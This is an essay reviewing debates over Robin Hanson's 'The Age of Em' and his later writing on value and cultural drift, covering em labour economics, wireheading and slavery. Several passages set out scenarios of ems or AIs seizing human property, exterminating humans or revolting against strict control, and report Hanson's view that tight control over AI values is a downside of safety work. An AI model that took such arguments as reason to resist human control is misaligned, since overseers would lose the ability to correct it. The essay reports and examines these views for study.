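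Hanson told Klein, who interviewed him for an MIT research group, "I'm not advocating for this world." But in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Baum (2017), who studies global catastrophic risks, called the book "pro-em" and found its case unpersuasive. Hanson replied in *Baum on Age of Em* that he had tried not to take much of a position on the em world's overall value. Baum had some grounds for his reading, since he could quote a proposal to subsidize technologies that would speed the arrival of ems. Wanting ems to arrive sooner is harder to reconcile with neutrality than wanting the transition to go smoothly.

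The ems' own approval is also weaker evidence than it looks. An employer who copies only people who love filing will get ems who say that a life of filing is good, and the same is true of almost any other job. Their approval should ease fears that ems will be miserable, but it does little to show that employers haven't selected or edited out something valuable, because the remaining ems wouldn't miss it.

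### Alexander's Ascended Economy

Alexander recommended the book highly and disputed little of its account of how ems would live in the early years. He doubted that ems would come before other kinds of AI or that they would stay as human as Hanson described.

Before turning to ems, Alexander attacked a kind of reasoning that infuriated him. Some people argue that because their ancestors would have been wrong to hate racial equality and secularism, whatever our descendants come to value must be better still. Alexander thought these people were only imagining values slightly more progressive than their own. In his view, value drift is worth worrying about only if future values might violate ours. He gave Hanson credit for describing such a future, but wasn't sure Hanson deserved credit for not being upset by it.

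Alexander admitted that a utilitarian would find it hard to object to people working eighteen hours a day if employers had selected them for being happy to do so. But the society in *Brave New World* also has little crime, plenty of food and full employment. He wanted to be able to defend his values while admitting that they were provincial and arbitrary. Hanson's comparison with our ancestors does little to rebut this position, because Alexander had already granted that they would be as horrified by us as we might be by ems.

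Alexander's main argument starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, and the chief executive wants a yacht. At the end of the chain, a mother drives her child to football practice. The company then replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search program and its chief executive with a business algorithm, and makes more money each time. Next, banks that lend only to grow replace its shareholders, and companies that move raw materials for other companies replace its customers. If this happens everywhere, the economy can build mines, railways and even spaceships without benefiting anybody. Alexander called this the Ascended Economy. He took the idea from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land, who didn't regard it as a dystopia. The idea also extends the traps Alexander had described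 in "Meditations on Moloch".

Alexander thought ems could reach almost the same point while still looking like people. Competition would first eliminate their leisure. Employers would then want to remove sexual desire and romantic attachment, which a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do. He expected this to happen about ten minutes after ems arrived. Ems would next get stimulants, and any em whose mind wandered at work would get a larger dose. Drugs such as Adderall have side effects in people, but an em has no body to damage, her owner can apply the effect to one part of her brain, and a saved copy can replace her if anything goes wrong.

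The last step is control of the brain's reward centre, often called wireheading. If ems controlled their own, questions about leisure would hardly matter, because they could feel as good as they liked at any time. If employers controlled it, Alexander thought the ems' condition would be more abject than slavery. Combined with the stimulants, it could produce workers who never thought about anything but the current task and never wanted to. Widespread moral horror wouldn't prevent this, because employers could copy the 1% of people who didn't mind.

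Alexander saw "almost no interesting difference" between this and the Ascended Economy. He wasn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious, since they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness. Even so, he didn't think this was the worst possible outcome. The economy might be morally neutral, either because nobody in it had conscious thoughts or because its workers were in stable bliss. Ordinary humans might live off their investments in enclaves, somewhat like the Amish. He thought this was worse than a future with a Friendly AI, but better than we have any right to expect.

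Alexander's scenario is a prediction up to the reward switch, and evidence about brains and labour markets could in principle confirm or refute it. His conclusion that nothing of value would remain is a value judgement, and he reached it too quickly. An employer would probably find ems equally useful whether they felt nothing, only concentration or constant bliss, but few people would care about all three equally. A surgeon absorbed in an operation is still conscious, even though she isn't thinking about love or philosophy.

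An exchange below another review bears on the charge that such an economy would be pointless. A reader asked what ems would produce if their output doubled every month. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling and the like. So ems would mostly build hardware to run ems who build hardware. This resembles Alexander's nightmare, but it also resembles a medieval village, which mostly grew food for the people who grew the food. We don't call the village pointless, because its people valued their lives. The em economy can also have a point if the ems' lives are worth something to them, however little it makes for anyone else.

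### Hanson's reply, and an em that runs on 10% less

In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson said that Alexander had accepted nearly everything the book covered in depth and disagreed only on two side topics, on which Hanson claimed less expertise. He described Alexander as preferring leisure to work so strongly that he couldn't see work-focused people as valuable. Hanson found this ironic, because Alexander had a demanding job as a psychiatrist and still wrote long, careful essays in his remaining time. He said that many copies of Alexander "pretty much just as he is" would be in demand in an em economy. Hanson added that most of the people we admire are workaholics, so we should be able to find value in workaholic ems too.

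This is a good defence of the ems in Hanson's book, but Alexander was mainly complaining about different ones. A workaholic psychiatrist can fall in love, change his mind about his job or spend an evening writing about the future. The ems Alexander feared couldn't want any of this, because someone had altered them. Even if the workaholic's life is full of value, that doesn't show whether theirs are.

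In his second argument, Hanson answered the complaint more directly. He thought Alexander undervalued what human traits do. These traits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to throw them out. Breaks improve productivity, whether or not the worker is well motivated. Letting the mind wander helps people find hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who understand office politics, and love and sex help form the relationships that work depends on. He concluded that thoughtless workers wouldn't be the most productive in the early em era.

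The argument about breaks is weaker for ems than for us. According to figures Alexander quoted from the book, mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores about 1% a minute, so a person needs to rest for roughly a tenth of the working day. A spur who works for an hour and then ends doesn't need to rest at all, because her original rested before making the copy. Competition would still keep workers rested, but most ems would remember a break from before they were copied rather than take one themselves.

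A commenter below Hanson's reply put the general problem more clearly, saying that a company would have no reason not to prefer an em who did the same work on 10% less processing power, so one slightly improved em and her copies could take over an industry. As an invented example, if an ordinary em costs $10,000 a year to run and the edited one costs $9,000, the edit's inventors can charge a licence fee of $500 a year per em and the employer still saves $500. In an industry with a million ems, the fee brings in $500 million a year, which will pay for a lot of research into the next edit. After seven such edits the em needs less than half of the original computing power, and after twenty only about 12%.

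Hanson's warning against wholesale replacement doesn't rule out this series of edits, because no single edit discards a mind and starts again. The series could still turn out well or badly for the ems. The saving might come from faster code that changes nothing about what they think or feel, or from removing the part of the brain that lets them enjoy music, and the employer's accounts would look the same in both cases.

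An edited em might not do the same work as an unedited one. It might draft contracts perfectly for an hour but miss the unusual clause that matters once a year. If so, employers would learn to distrust cheap edits, as Hanson suggested. But ems are unusually easy to test. At a thousand times human speed, a trial that lasts a year for the em takes less than nine hours. Alexander pointed out that researchers could also run randomized trials on thousands of copies and restore any that they damaged. Such trials would show whether a wandering mind has hidden benefits.

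How far the editing could go therefore depends on how well anyone understands brains by then. Hanson's scenario assumes that minds are so complicated that ems live through many subjective centuries before anyone can redesign them or build a human-level AI from scratch. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey named this as one of the assumptions he found most uncertain. Hanson allowed for modest improvements, at most a doubling of IQ, and McCluskey doubted that Hanson's reasons would convince many sceptics. A reader of another review found it hard to imagine emulating a whole brain without first understanding its parts far better than we do now. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that could be cut out while the rest went on working. That was true in 2016, but the reader was asking about a world with unlimited brains to experiment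 on.

Hanson ended his reply by saying that he wasn't offering "long term assurances" and that it is quite reasonable to worry about what we will lose. His defence of human traits covered only the early em era, which he estimated would end within a couple of years, whereas Alexander's argument was about where the process leads.

### How much leisure an em could afford

McCluskey also asked how close to subsistence ems would live. He thought it mattered whether wages were 50% above subsistence or only 1%, and feared that short summaries of the book would hide the difference. He read Hanson as hinting at the larger figure.

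In a simple model, an em pays the same for every hour she runs, whether she is working, playing or asleep, and has no other expenses. Her wages therefore have to cover all of those hours.

| Wage for an hour's work, as a multiple of the cost of running for an hour | Time off that each hour of work pays for |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | 36 seconds |
| 1.5 | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 1 hour |
| 4 | 3 hours |

An em who works twelve hours in every twenty-four needs an hourly wage of twice her hourly running costs, which is well within Hanson's factor of four. His wage forecast is therefore consistent with his picture of hard-working ems with some leisure, but also with a world with almost no leisure. One of Hanson's readers asked what would give ems any free time for projects that nobody will pay for. In this model, that time comes from the gap between wages and running costs, which competition keeps narrowing.

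McCluskey also doubted that "poor" is the right word for ems. Hanson wrote that wealth per em would fall greatly, but one could just as well describe ems as rich people with very high living expenses. An em with a palace, perfect health and no spare time is poor in one respect and very rich in others, and McCluskey didn't think any objective unit would settle which description is correct.

### Caplan on robot-like ems

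Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, listed ten weaknesses of the book on Econlib in June 2016. He complained that Hanson claimed to avoid the philosophy of mind but quietly assumed that ems are as human as we are. Hanson used "your descendants" to mean ems, whereas Caplan thought almost everyone else would mean biological humans. Caplan argued that a neutral author would have given each group about half of the book. In a follow-up on Econlib, he estimated that humans got about 2%, and asked why "mere simulations" would be conscious.

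If Caplan is right to doubt that ems are conscious, almost all that matters morally about the em world is how it treats humans. But he gave no argument for his doubt in these posts, and the amount of space Hanson gave each group has no bearing on it. Hanson had reason to write mostly about ems whether or not they feel anything, because they would do nearly all the work. He later observed that when people imagine stepping into a *Star Trek* transporter, only about half regard the person who steps out as themselves, but when they imagine stepping out, nearly all regard the person who stepped in as themselves. He concluded that we identify more with our ancestors than with our descendants, which may explain why the word "descendants" caused trouble. Ems may therefore think of themselves as our heirs long before we agree.

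Caplan also disputed a premise of the parity argument, Hanson's claim that readers would find their ancestors stranger than they suppose. Caplan had read a great deal of old literature and saw "a largely constant human nature" in it, and he found Shakespeare's characters more believable than those in modern fiction. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that this was a tiny point on which little else in the book depended. The forecasts about wages and cities do depend little on it, but the comparison with our ancestors also supports Hanson's request for tolerance towards ems, which is weaker if human nature has hardly changed.

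Caplan mainly objected that employers would copy the most robot-like humans available, humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint. He therefore thought talk of ems' love lives and religion was silly, and in a later Econlib post (2016) he said that at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. He also expected the ems to be slaves, since neither most people nor the law would regard them as human. Docile slaves, he argued, are more profitable than rebellious ones because the owner needn't spend anything on frightening them.

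Hanson thought that low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery. If a free em costs $12,000 a year and her hardware costs $10,000, an owner who pays only for hardware saves a sixth. That is a modest saving, though the commenter who mentioned a 10% improvement would call it plenty. At the top of Hanson's range, where wages are four times running costs, the owner would save three quarters. Hanson's stronger reason, which Alexander also reported, is that slaves tend to work less well than free people. Caplan could answer that this is why employers would copy docile people.

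After reading up on the economics of slavery, Hanson wrote in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias that he still couldn't find a rationale for the claim that all ems would be slaves, let alone slaves without human-like personalities. In an earlier post on the blog, *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he said he didn't think how docile ems were mattered much for most of the book. But it matters a great deal for judging the em world, because Hanson's best evidence that ems would have good lives was that they would be recognizable people who had agreed to their work and were glad to exist.

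Caplan and Alexander both expected competition to produce ems with little inner life beyond their work, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions. Alexander thought this would strip the em world of what makes it worth having. Caplan thought it would keep humans safely in charge and very rich, and said he hoped the age of em would come, though he considered it astronomically unlikely. Their disagreement depends on whether the future should contain ems who live full lives or only humans who do, a question that no discovery about labour markets could settle.

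### The humans left behind

As he had in 1994, Hanson expected biological humans to lose their wages and live well on their investments. In a passage that Baum quotes, he warned that people who owned no part of the em economy were "likely to starve".

Caplan accepted that humans would do very well if the peace held, but he used Hanson's own speeds to argue that it might not. If each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he reckoned, the chance in one human year is about 40%. That figure requires about a hundred em generations a year. At a thousand times human speed, a year holds only forty generations of twenty-five years, and the formula

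*1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18*

gives a risk of about 18%. The result is still alarming for a single year. The calculation treats each generation's risk as separate and constant, whereas Caplan expected the risk to grow as ems developed an identity and social life of their own.

Baum thought that profit-driven ems, being much cleverer than humans, would find ways to trick or threaten humans out of their wealth. Hanson replied that clever people haven't taken everything from the rest of us, and he again compared humans to retirees, who keep their wealth. The sociologist Steve Fuller, whose review Hanson quoted before it appeared, thought our treatment of other primates was a more worrying precedent. Hanson conceded that with enough change ems could come to see humans much as we see animals, even if the two groups still shared a language.

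Caplan and Hanson debated the subject in public in October 2016. In a comment below Caplan's account on Econlib (2016), Hanson corrected a statement that he gave ems a 30% chance of exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. He said he had meant to say "at most" 30%, and wasn't sure what he had said. Even as an upper limit, 30% is strikingly high for someone who had told readers they could hope for a comfortable retirement.

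Hanson told both academic reviewers that humans should worry more about what follows the age of em, since that age might last only a year or two. One of Alexander's readers, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought this left out the most important part of the story. Ems would eventually build an AI far more capable than themselves. They would do so in fierce competition, and some competitors would have been edited to hold strange or unethical values. The questions about foom and control of AI would then return, with ems in place of today's programmers.

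### Whether ems will come first

All of this assumes that ems arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, which Alexander thought unlikely. In surveys, AI researchers generally predicted human-level AI in less than fifty years. Hanson relied instead on his own conversations with experts, who told him that their fields had made only 5 to 10% of the progress needed for human-level AI in the past twenty years. At that rate, reaching it would take two to four centuries. For brain emulation, he used a few hopeful articles by futurists, and Alexander objected that, as far as he could tell, Hanson hadn't asked any neuroscientists.

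Alexander also pointed out that engineers usually build a machine that does a job long before they can copy the animal that does it. We have cars but no artificial muscles to match a horse's, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings. In 2016 computers could beat chess grandmasters, while brain modellers were still struggling to make a simulated worm wriggle.

According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), by September 2025 computer models of the worm *C. elegans* reproduced some of its basic behaviour, and models of the fruit fly's whole brain predicted how certain circuits control feeding and grooming. Researchers had complete wiring diagrams for both animals. For the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction covered one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample was about the same size, less than a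 millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. No laboratory had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on emulation.

The cost of reconstructing a neuron had fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Storing the images would take more than two billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless thought scanning a mammal's brain was difficult rather than impossible, because dead tissue doesn't have to be scanned quickly. They were less hopeful about learning what each cell does, since nobody can yet infer that reliably from its shape and connections. If cell models are the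 last part to be ready, the transition could be sudden and one-sided, a possibility Hanson had allowed for in his debates with Yudkowsky.

Gaps of this size don't close in a year, so the situation is unlikely to be very different in 2026. AI systems that aren't based on scanned brains can already write, program and hold a conversation, and companies use them for office work. Ems now look very unlikely to come first. This weakens Hanson's answer to Alexander more than it weakens Alexander's worry. Hanson argued that competition would repair and reuse the traits ems inherit from us, but an AI that isn't a copy of anyone doesn't start with those traits, except for any it picks up from human writing and training.

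## How Hanson's view of value drift developed after 2016

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made AI a public worry, Hanson returned to the question of whether we should accept descendants with different values. People were now arguing about language models rather than ems, but his answer was much the same as in 2010. About a year later, he was telling audiences that he was scared by how his own society's values were changing. That sounds like the fear behind Nesov's "Value Deathism", so Hanson, who had been the chief defender of changing values, may have become less accepting of them.

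### Fear of AI as fear of the future

Many people who worry about AI want it to be "aligned", meaning that it reliably does what humans want. In *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear*, Hanson (2023) replied that even without AI, "our default future was never going to be aligned". He assumed that human cultures can take very different forms, and that for a hundred thousand years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expected that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so.

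If change sped up to fifty times today's pace, a woman who was thirty when this began would see two thousand years' worth of change by the age of seventy. Her younger neighbours might seem as foreign to her as she would to an ancient Roman, and they would have more power than she did. Hanson thought such generations could well come into conflict.

He considered this close to what people fear from foom. A foom would produce descendants from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting, but he doubted that this difference could matter so much. It would also involve much faster change, which he found implausible. But he granted that a single conquering AI would be less likely than a whole changing world to respect the property of obsolete humans. Even without a foom, he wrote, the hope that older minds could retire on their investments was "far from assured" if a decade brought as much cultural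 change as a thousand years do now. He had sounded more confident in 2009, when he advised people to rely on law for a comfortable retirement among robots.

One reader pointed out that Hanson's list left out "all humans die". The omission matters because the parity argument compares future change with ordinary succession, where parents grow old and leave the world to children they have raised. That comparison doesn't obviously cover heirs who kill their parents. In a note added to the post, Hanson answered that anyone who fears AIs more for this reason must think human descendants are far less likely to kill earlier generations, however fast their culture changes. He asked readers how sure they were of that. Someone who isn't sure has a reason to worry about fast-changing humans too, but that doesn't justify worrying less about AI.

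In his *Quillette* essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) attributed people's readiness to "other" AIs, or treat them as outsiders, partly to prejudice and partly to "simply fear of change". He may be right about many people's motives, but that would not make their beliefs about AI false.

### Whether AIs would be our heirs

Hanson also recorded several conversations with people who disagreed with him, and Lantz paraphrased some of them at length in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. In the first, Hanson told Katja Grace that AIs would probably inherit many of our values, because an AI that acts as if it shares them is a better product. He argued that children acquire values in much the same way, through pressure to act as if they already had them.

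Grace worried about AIs that want only profit. Hanson replied that people want profit too, and often can't tell whether they want money in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make money. Grace agreed, but said that a world where a number in a ledger keeps growing and nobody enjoys anything would lack whatever it is she cares about. Hanson suggested that customers who shared her concern would pay perhaps 5% more for AIs with real experiences. Grace thought they might prefer assistants without any.

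In 2008, Yudkowsky asked Hanson how anything good would survive if almost nobody valued it for its own sake. Customer demand is one answer, but a weak one, because buyers can check only whether an AI seems to have experiences.

Hanson asked Grace how general the values worth preserving should be. Someone might not mind losing a particular song if hip hop survives, or hip hop if music survives, or even music if something equally complex and skilful replaces it. He knew of no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answered that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value. Hanson was more afraid that humanity would stay in the solar system to keep its descendants from changing, and slowly decay there. He preferred descendants who spread across the galaxies, even if they became very strange.

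The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI is very likely to destroy everything of value, told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. He attributed this to something consistent in how biological humans adapt to their surroundings. Since he tolerates so much change in human values, a general fear of the future can't explain his fear of AI.

A commenter on Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* mockingly summed up Hanson's argument: since we can't make future humans keep our values, we should be fine with AIs murdering us in the next decade. Another commenter replied that Hanson expects AIs to start out fairly human and to keep much of what we are, and added that earlier humans wouldn't endorse value drift among their own descendants either.

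### Trends and mechanisms

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* responds to a different post, in which Hanson summarized his views on AI risk. He had predicted from past growth that the move to an AI economy would take about a decade, which he thought was plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal any alignment problems.

The essay objects that a trend is no substitute for knowing how something works. To judge whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity, you would study the explosion rather than point out that the world economy has never changed so much within minutes. A commenter, apparently Hanson, replied that the essay offered no other basis for estimating rates of change and relied on many unlikely assumptions. The reply is partly fair, because physicists understand bombs far better than anyone understands foom. But our ignorance about foom doesn't make a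 trend based on a few past transitions any more reliable.

The essay hardly mentions values. It grants that if superhuman AI ever exists and hasn't killed us, the most important claims of people who expect doom must already be wrong. They therefore needn't dispute Hanson's comparison between AIs and children, because they don't expect us to live to see how the AIs turn out.

### What Carlsmith accepted and rejected

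Carlsmith tried to state Hanson's complaint as an argument in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). In Carlsmith's version, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill or rob us and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims, so he attributes the extra fear to favouritism towards our own group.

Carlsmith answered that people like Yudkowsky are generally happy to care about the welfare of digital minds and don't object to silicon. He also argued that some differences justify fear. If Bob, unlike you, likes to murder people, you have good reason to keep him away from power. Carlsmith added that every ethical view has to draw lines somewhere. For example, we think it's fine to own a laptop but not a slave.

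He also rejected Hanson's main reason for thinking that AIs will resemble us. He thought Hanson was too quick to infer that AIs trained to fit into the human economy would have values like ours, and that he assumed too readily that laws would protect humans once AIs held most of the hard power. A commenter defended Hanson by pointing out that clever people have never united against everyone else, so AIs may not unite against humans either. Hanson had made much the same argument in 2009, when he explained why short people don't kill all the tall people.

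Carlsmith found more merit in Hanson's claim that future humans will differ from us more than people expect, though he suspected that Hanson exaggerated how much our values would horrify the ancient Greeks. But if Hanson is right and human values would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, anyone who cares about that future has a reason to control future humans more, but no new reason to loosen control over AIs.

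Hanson often asks whether we're glad that our ancestors didn't fix our values. Carlsmith called this a bad test, because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. Even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had stopped them from wanting it. He proposed asking instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they left us alone. Perhaps they would, if someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong. But Hanson denies that reasoning caused most of the change in values since then. He seems to be saying both that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection and that we should leave our descendants alone as the Greeks left us.

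Carlsmith still felt uneasy about controlling what future people value, and thought that planning to control AIs should make us uneasy too. In a later essay, he compared such control with the scenario in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, in which one generation gains the power to decide what all later generations will value. Lewis feared that if those people didn't believe in an objective morality, they would treat their descendants as a poultry-keeper treats his birds. Carlsmith thought our generation might well gain that kind of power. He added that, if Yudkowsky is right, we can't simply decline to use it, because the easiest values to give an AI would lead it to kill us.

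### Drift that nothing corrects

Hanson's later term, "cultural drift", is narrower than value drift. It resembles the biological term "genetic drift", which means random change in a population's genes rather than change caused by selection.

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson distinguished things that people can easily vary on their own, such as songs and technology, from shared norms and markers of status. Anyone can try a new tool, and the neighbours will copy it if it works. But in a society where respectable people marry at thirty, a couple who marry at eighteen can't find out whether the whole society would do better with earlier marriage, because everyone around them still follows the later norm. Selection can improve such norms only by acting on whole cultures, as some grow or attract imitators and others disappear.

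Selection of this kind needs many separate cultures. Suppose, for illustration, that nine out of ten random changes in norms do harm. A single culture making one change has a 10% chance of improving. If ten cultures each make a different change, the chance that at least one improves is about 65%, and with a hundred it's almost certain. The improvement still has to spread, either because the better culture outgrows the others or because they copy it.

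Hanson thought that the world has much less cultural variety than a few centuries ago, that selection is much weaker, and that norms change faster within each culture. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of his talk at the 2024 Manifest conference, adds that famine and war have become less common, so fewer cultures fail. In the talk, Hanson said he was "scared, because this is a really big fundamental problem".

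Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, wrote that recent changes in norms were "not mostly driven by reason", and he saw this as a reason to be alarmed about humans. He had said much the same in his conversations about AI the year before, but had used it then to argue against holding AIs to a higher standard than humans.

He treated falling fertility as one likely consequence of drift. If births keep declining, the world's population will start to fall within a few decades, and he expected innovation to stop for a long time afterwards. He estimated we have only about fifty to seventy years' worth of progress left at the earlier rate. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he predicted that if nothing big changes, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, which have long doubled every twenty years, will eclipse the rest of us within a few centuries. At that rate, a group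 of one million would pass a billion in two hundred years, but it would have to maintain its birth rate and retain most of its children as members while growing a thousandfold.

Low fertility suggests that modern norms are bad at producing descendants, but it doesn't show that those norms changed at random. One reader blamed capitalism, because companies press employees to put work ahead of family and advertisers persuade people to want goods more than children. If so, selection is working efficiently on companies, and low birth rates are a side effect. That would be awkward for Hanson, who came to see capitalism as a possible cure.

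### Whether Hanson gave ground

*Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson's plainest admission that he had changed his mind, from his post "Betrayed by Culture". He wrote that since learning about cultural drift, "I do in fact see my culture as broken". He said he had lost trust in something he had deeply loved, and that he would stay loyal to his loved ones but could no longer be loyal to his culture's key norms. The diagnosis was partly old, since he had already called our era unadaptive in his 2009 "dream time" essay, but he now also felt betrayed by his culture.

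This is the best evidence that Hanson came to share Nesov's fear. It also weakens the parity argument, because if the last few centuries of change have broken his culture, they are a poor precedent for letting AIs change as they like.

Hanson also became more interested in steering cultural change. In 2010 he had seen little point in trying any time soon to coordinate against future changes in values. Later he hoped his culture might reform itself, perhaps through futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He wanted to tie futarchy to a "sacred long-term goal". This resembles Nesov's wish to bind the future to something we care about now, though Hanson thought all such reforms were unlikely to succeed.

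Yet Hanson denied having changed his mind about AI. In the post on digital minds, he wrote, "I still say that we should accept digital minds changing their cultures and values". He meant changes of roughly the kind and extent that humans would have gone through without AI, even if digital minds went through them much faster. This fits his older posts. In 2008 he credited competition with producing most of what we inherit, and the changes he called "ok" in 2010 were ones he expected evolution to cause in a competitive world.

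Hanson seems to have always trusted selection and later come to fear changes that escape it. But he hadn't clearly distinguished those changes from ones shaped by selection in 2010, when he compared future generations with ours without asking whether selection had shaped the difference. When he later made the distinction, he narrowed the range of change he was willing to defend. He also didn't want selection to keep working by its old methods, and in his post "Directed Culture Trials" he called for new ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation".

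| Change | By Nesov's standard | By Hanson's later standard |
|---|---|---|
| Human norms wander and birth rates collapse | A loss | A loss |
| Competition gives AIs values that spread better than ours | A loss | A cure for drift |
| Laws tie AIs to human culture as it is now | Better, if this preserves what we care about | A loss, because AIs would drift along with us |

Hanson recommended nearly the opposite of tight control over what AIs value, although he would have had good reason to support such control if he had adopted Nesov's standard. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he said he was "now a bit more optimistic", because people who don't want capitalism to control more of human life might still let it shape AIs. He thought this could fail if people loved AIs so much that they protected them from competition, or hated AIs so much that they forced them to follow human culture.

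In "Don't Enslave Digital Minds", Hanson judged competition among ems or AIs to be the most likely remedy for cultural drift, though he thought ems and AIs probably wouldn't arrive in time. He wrote that we should be "eager, not reluctant" to have this competition. In 2016 he had told an interviewer that he wasn't advocating the em world, so on this question he moved further from Nesov. The EA Forum's page on Hanson lists a link, posted in January 2026, to his piece "If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?" The title plays on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and doesn't suggest that Hanson had accepted the fragility of value.

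### Would competition among AIs fix anything?

Hanson thought digital minds could drift too, since AIs made in our image would also take their norms from a shared culture. But he expected much stronger selection among them, because subsistence wages would bring back poverty, disease and war as threats to badly adapted cultures. A reader asked how disease could threaten a virtual world. Hanson's argument doesn't depend on disease, since an em who can't pay for her hardware stops running.

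He was less sure about cultural variety, because cheap communication would push digital minds towards one culture, but different groups might handle the transition to AI differently. He thought strict human control would prevent AIs from developing their own cultures, so humans and AIs would go on drifting together until the AIs revolted. He considered this a neglected downside of AI safety work.

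Several readers objected to the word "adaptive". One pointed out that a culture can spread well without helping its members have children, and that an AI can earn money for its owner without helping anyone else. Competition would lead people to copy the profitable AI whatever it did to human culture or birth rates. Another asked why we should want better-adapted AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out altogether.

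Hanson could not understand why people expected digital minds with new cultures to exterminate us soon. Yet in 2023 he had doubted that older minds would be allowed to retire in peace if culture changed fast enough. Extermination is worse than losing one's savings, but both become possible when the powerful stop respecting the claims of the weak.

A reader of "Don't Enslave Digital Minds" imagined an AI that wants only to clean houses. Letting it clean wouldn't be slavery, and the AI might even deserve moral concern, but the reader didn't want a future in which every mind had inherited its values. A Stone Age hunter who saw our world would find much of it incomprehensible but would recognize families, love and beauty, which he would not find in a world of clean, empty houses.

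If house-cleaning minds outcompeted all others, their culture would be perfectly adaptive. Hanson wrote that he wanted all our descendants to "thrive and fulfill their potentials", and he may well have thought that such a world would not meet that goal. If so, thriving must mean more than winning the competition, and he didn't explain in these posts what else it involves.
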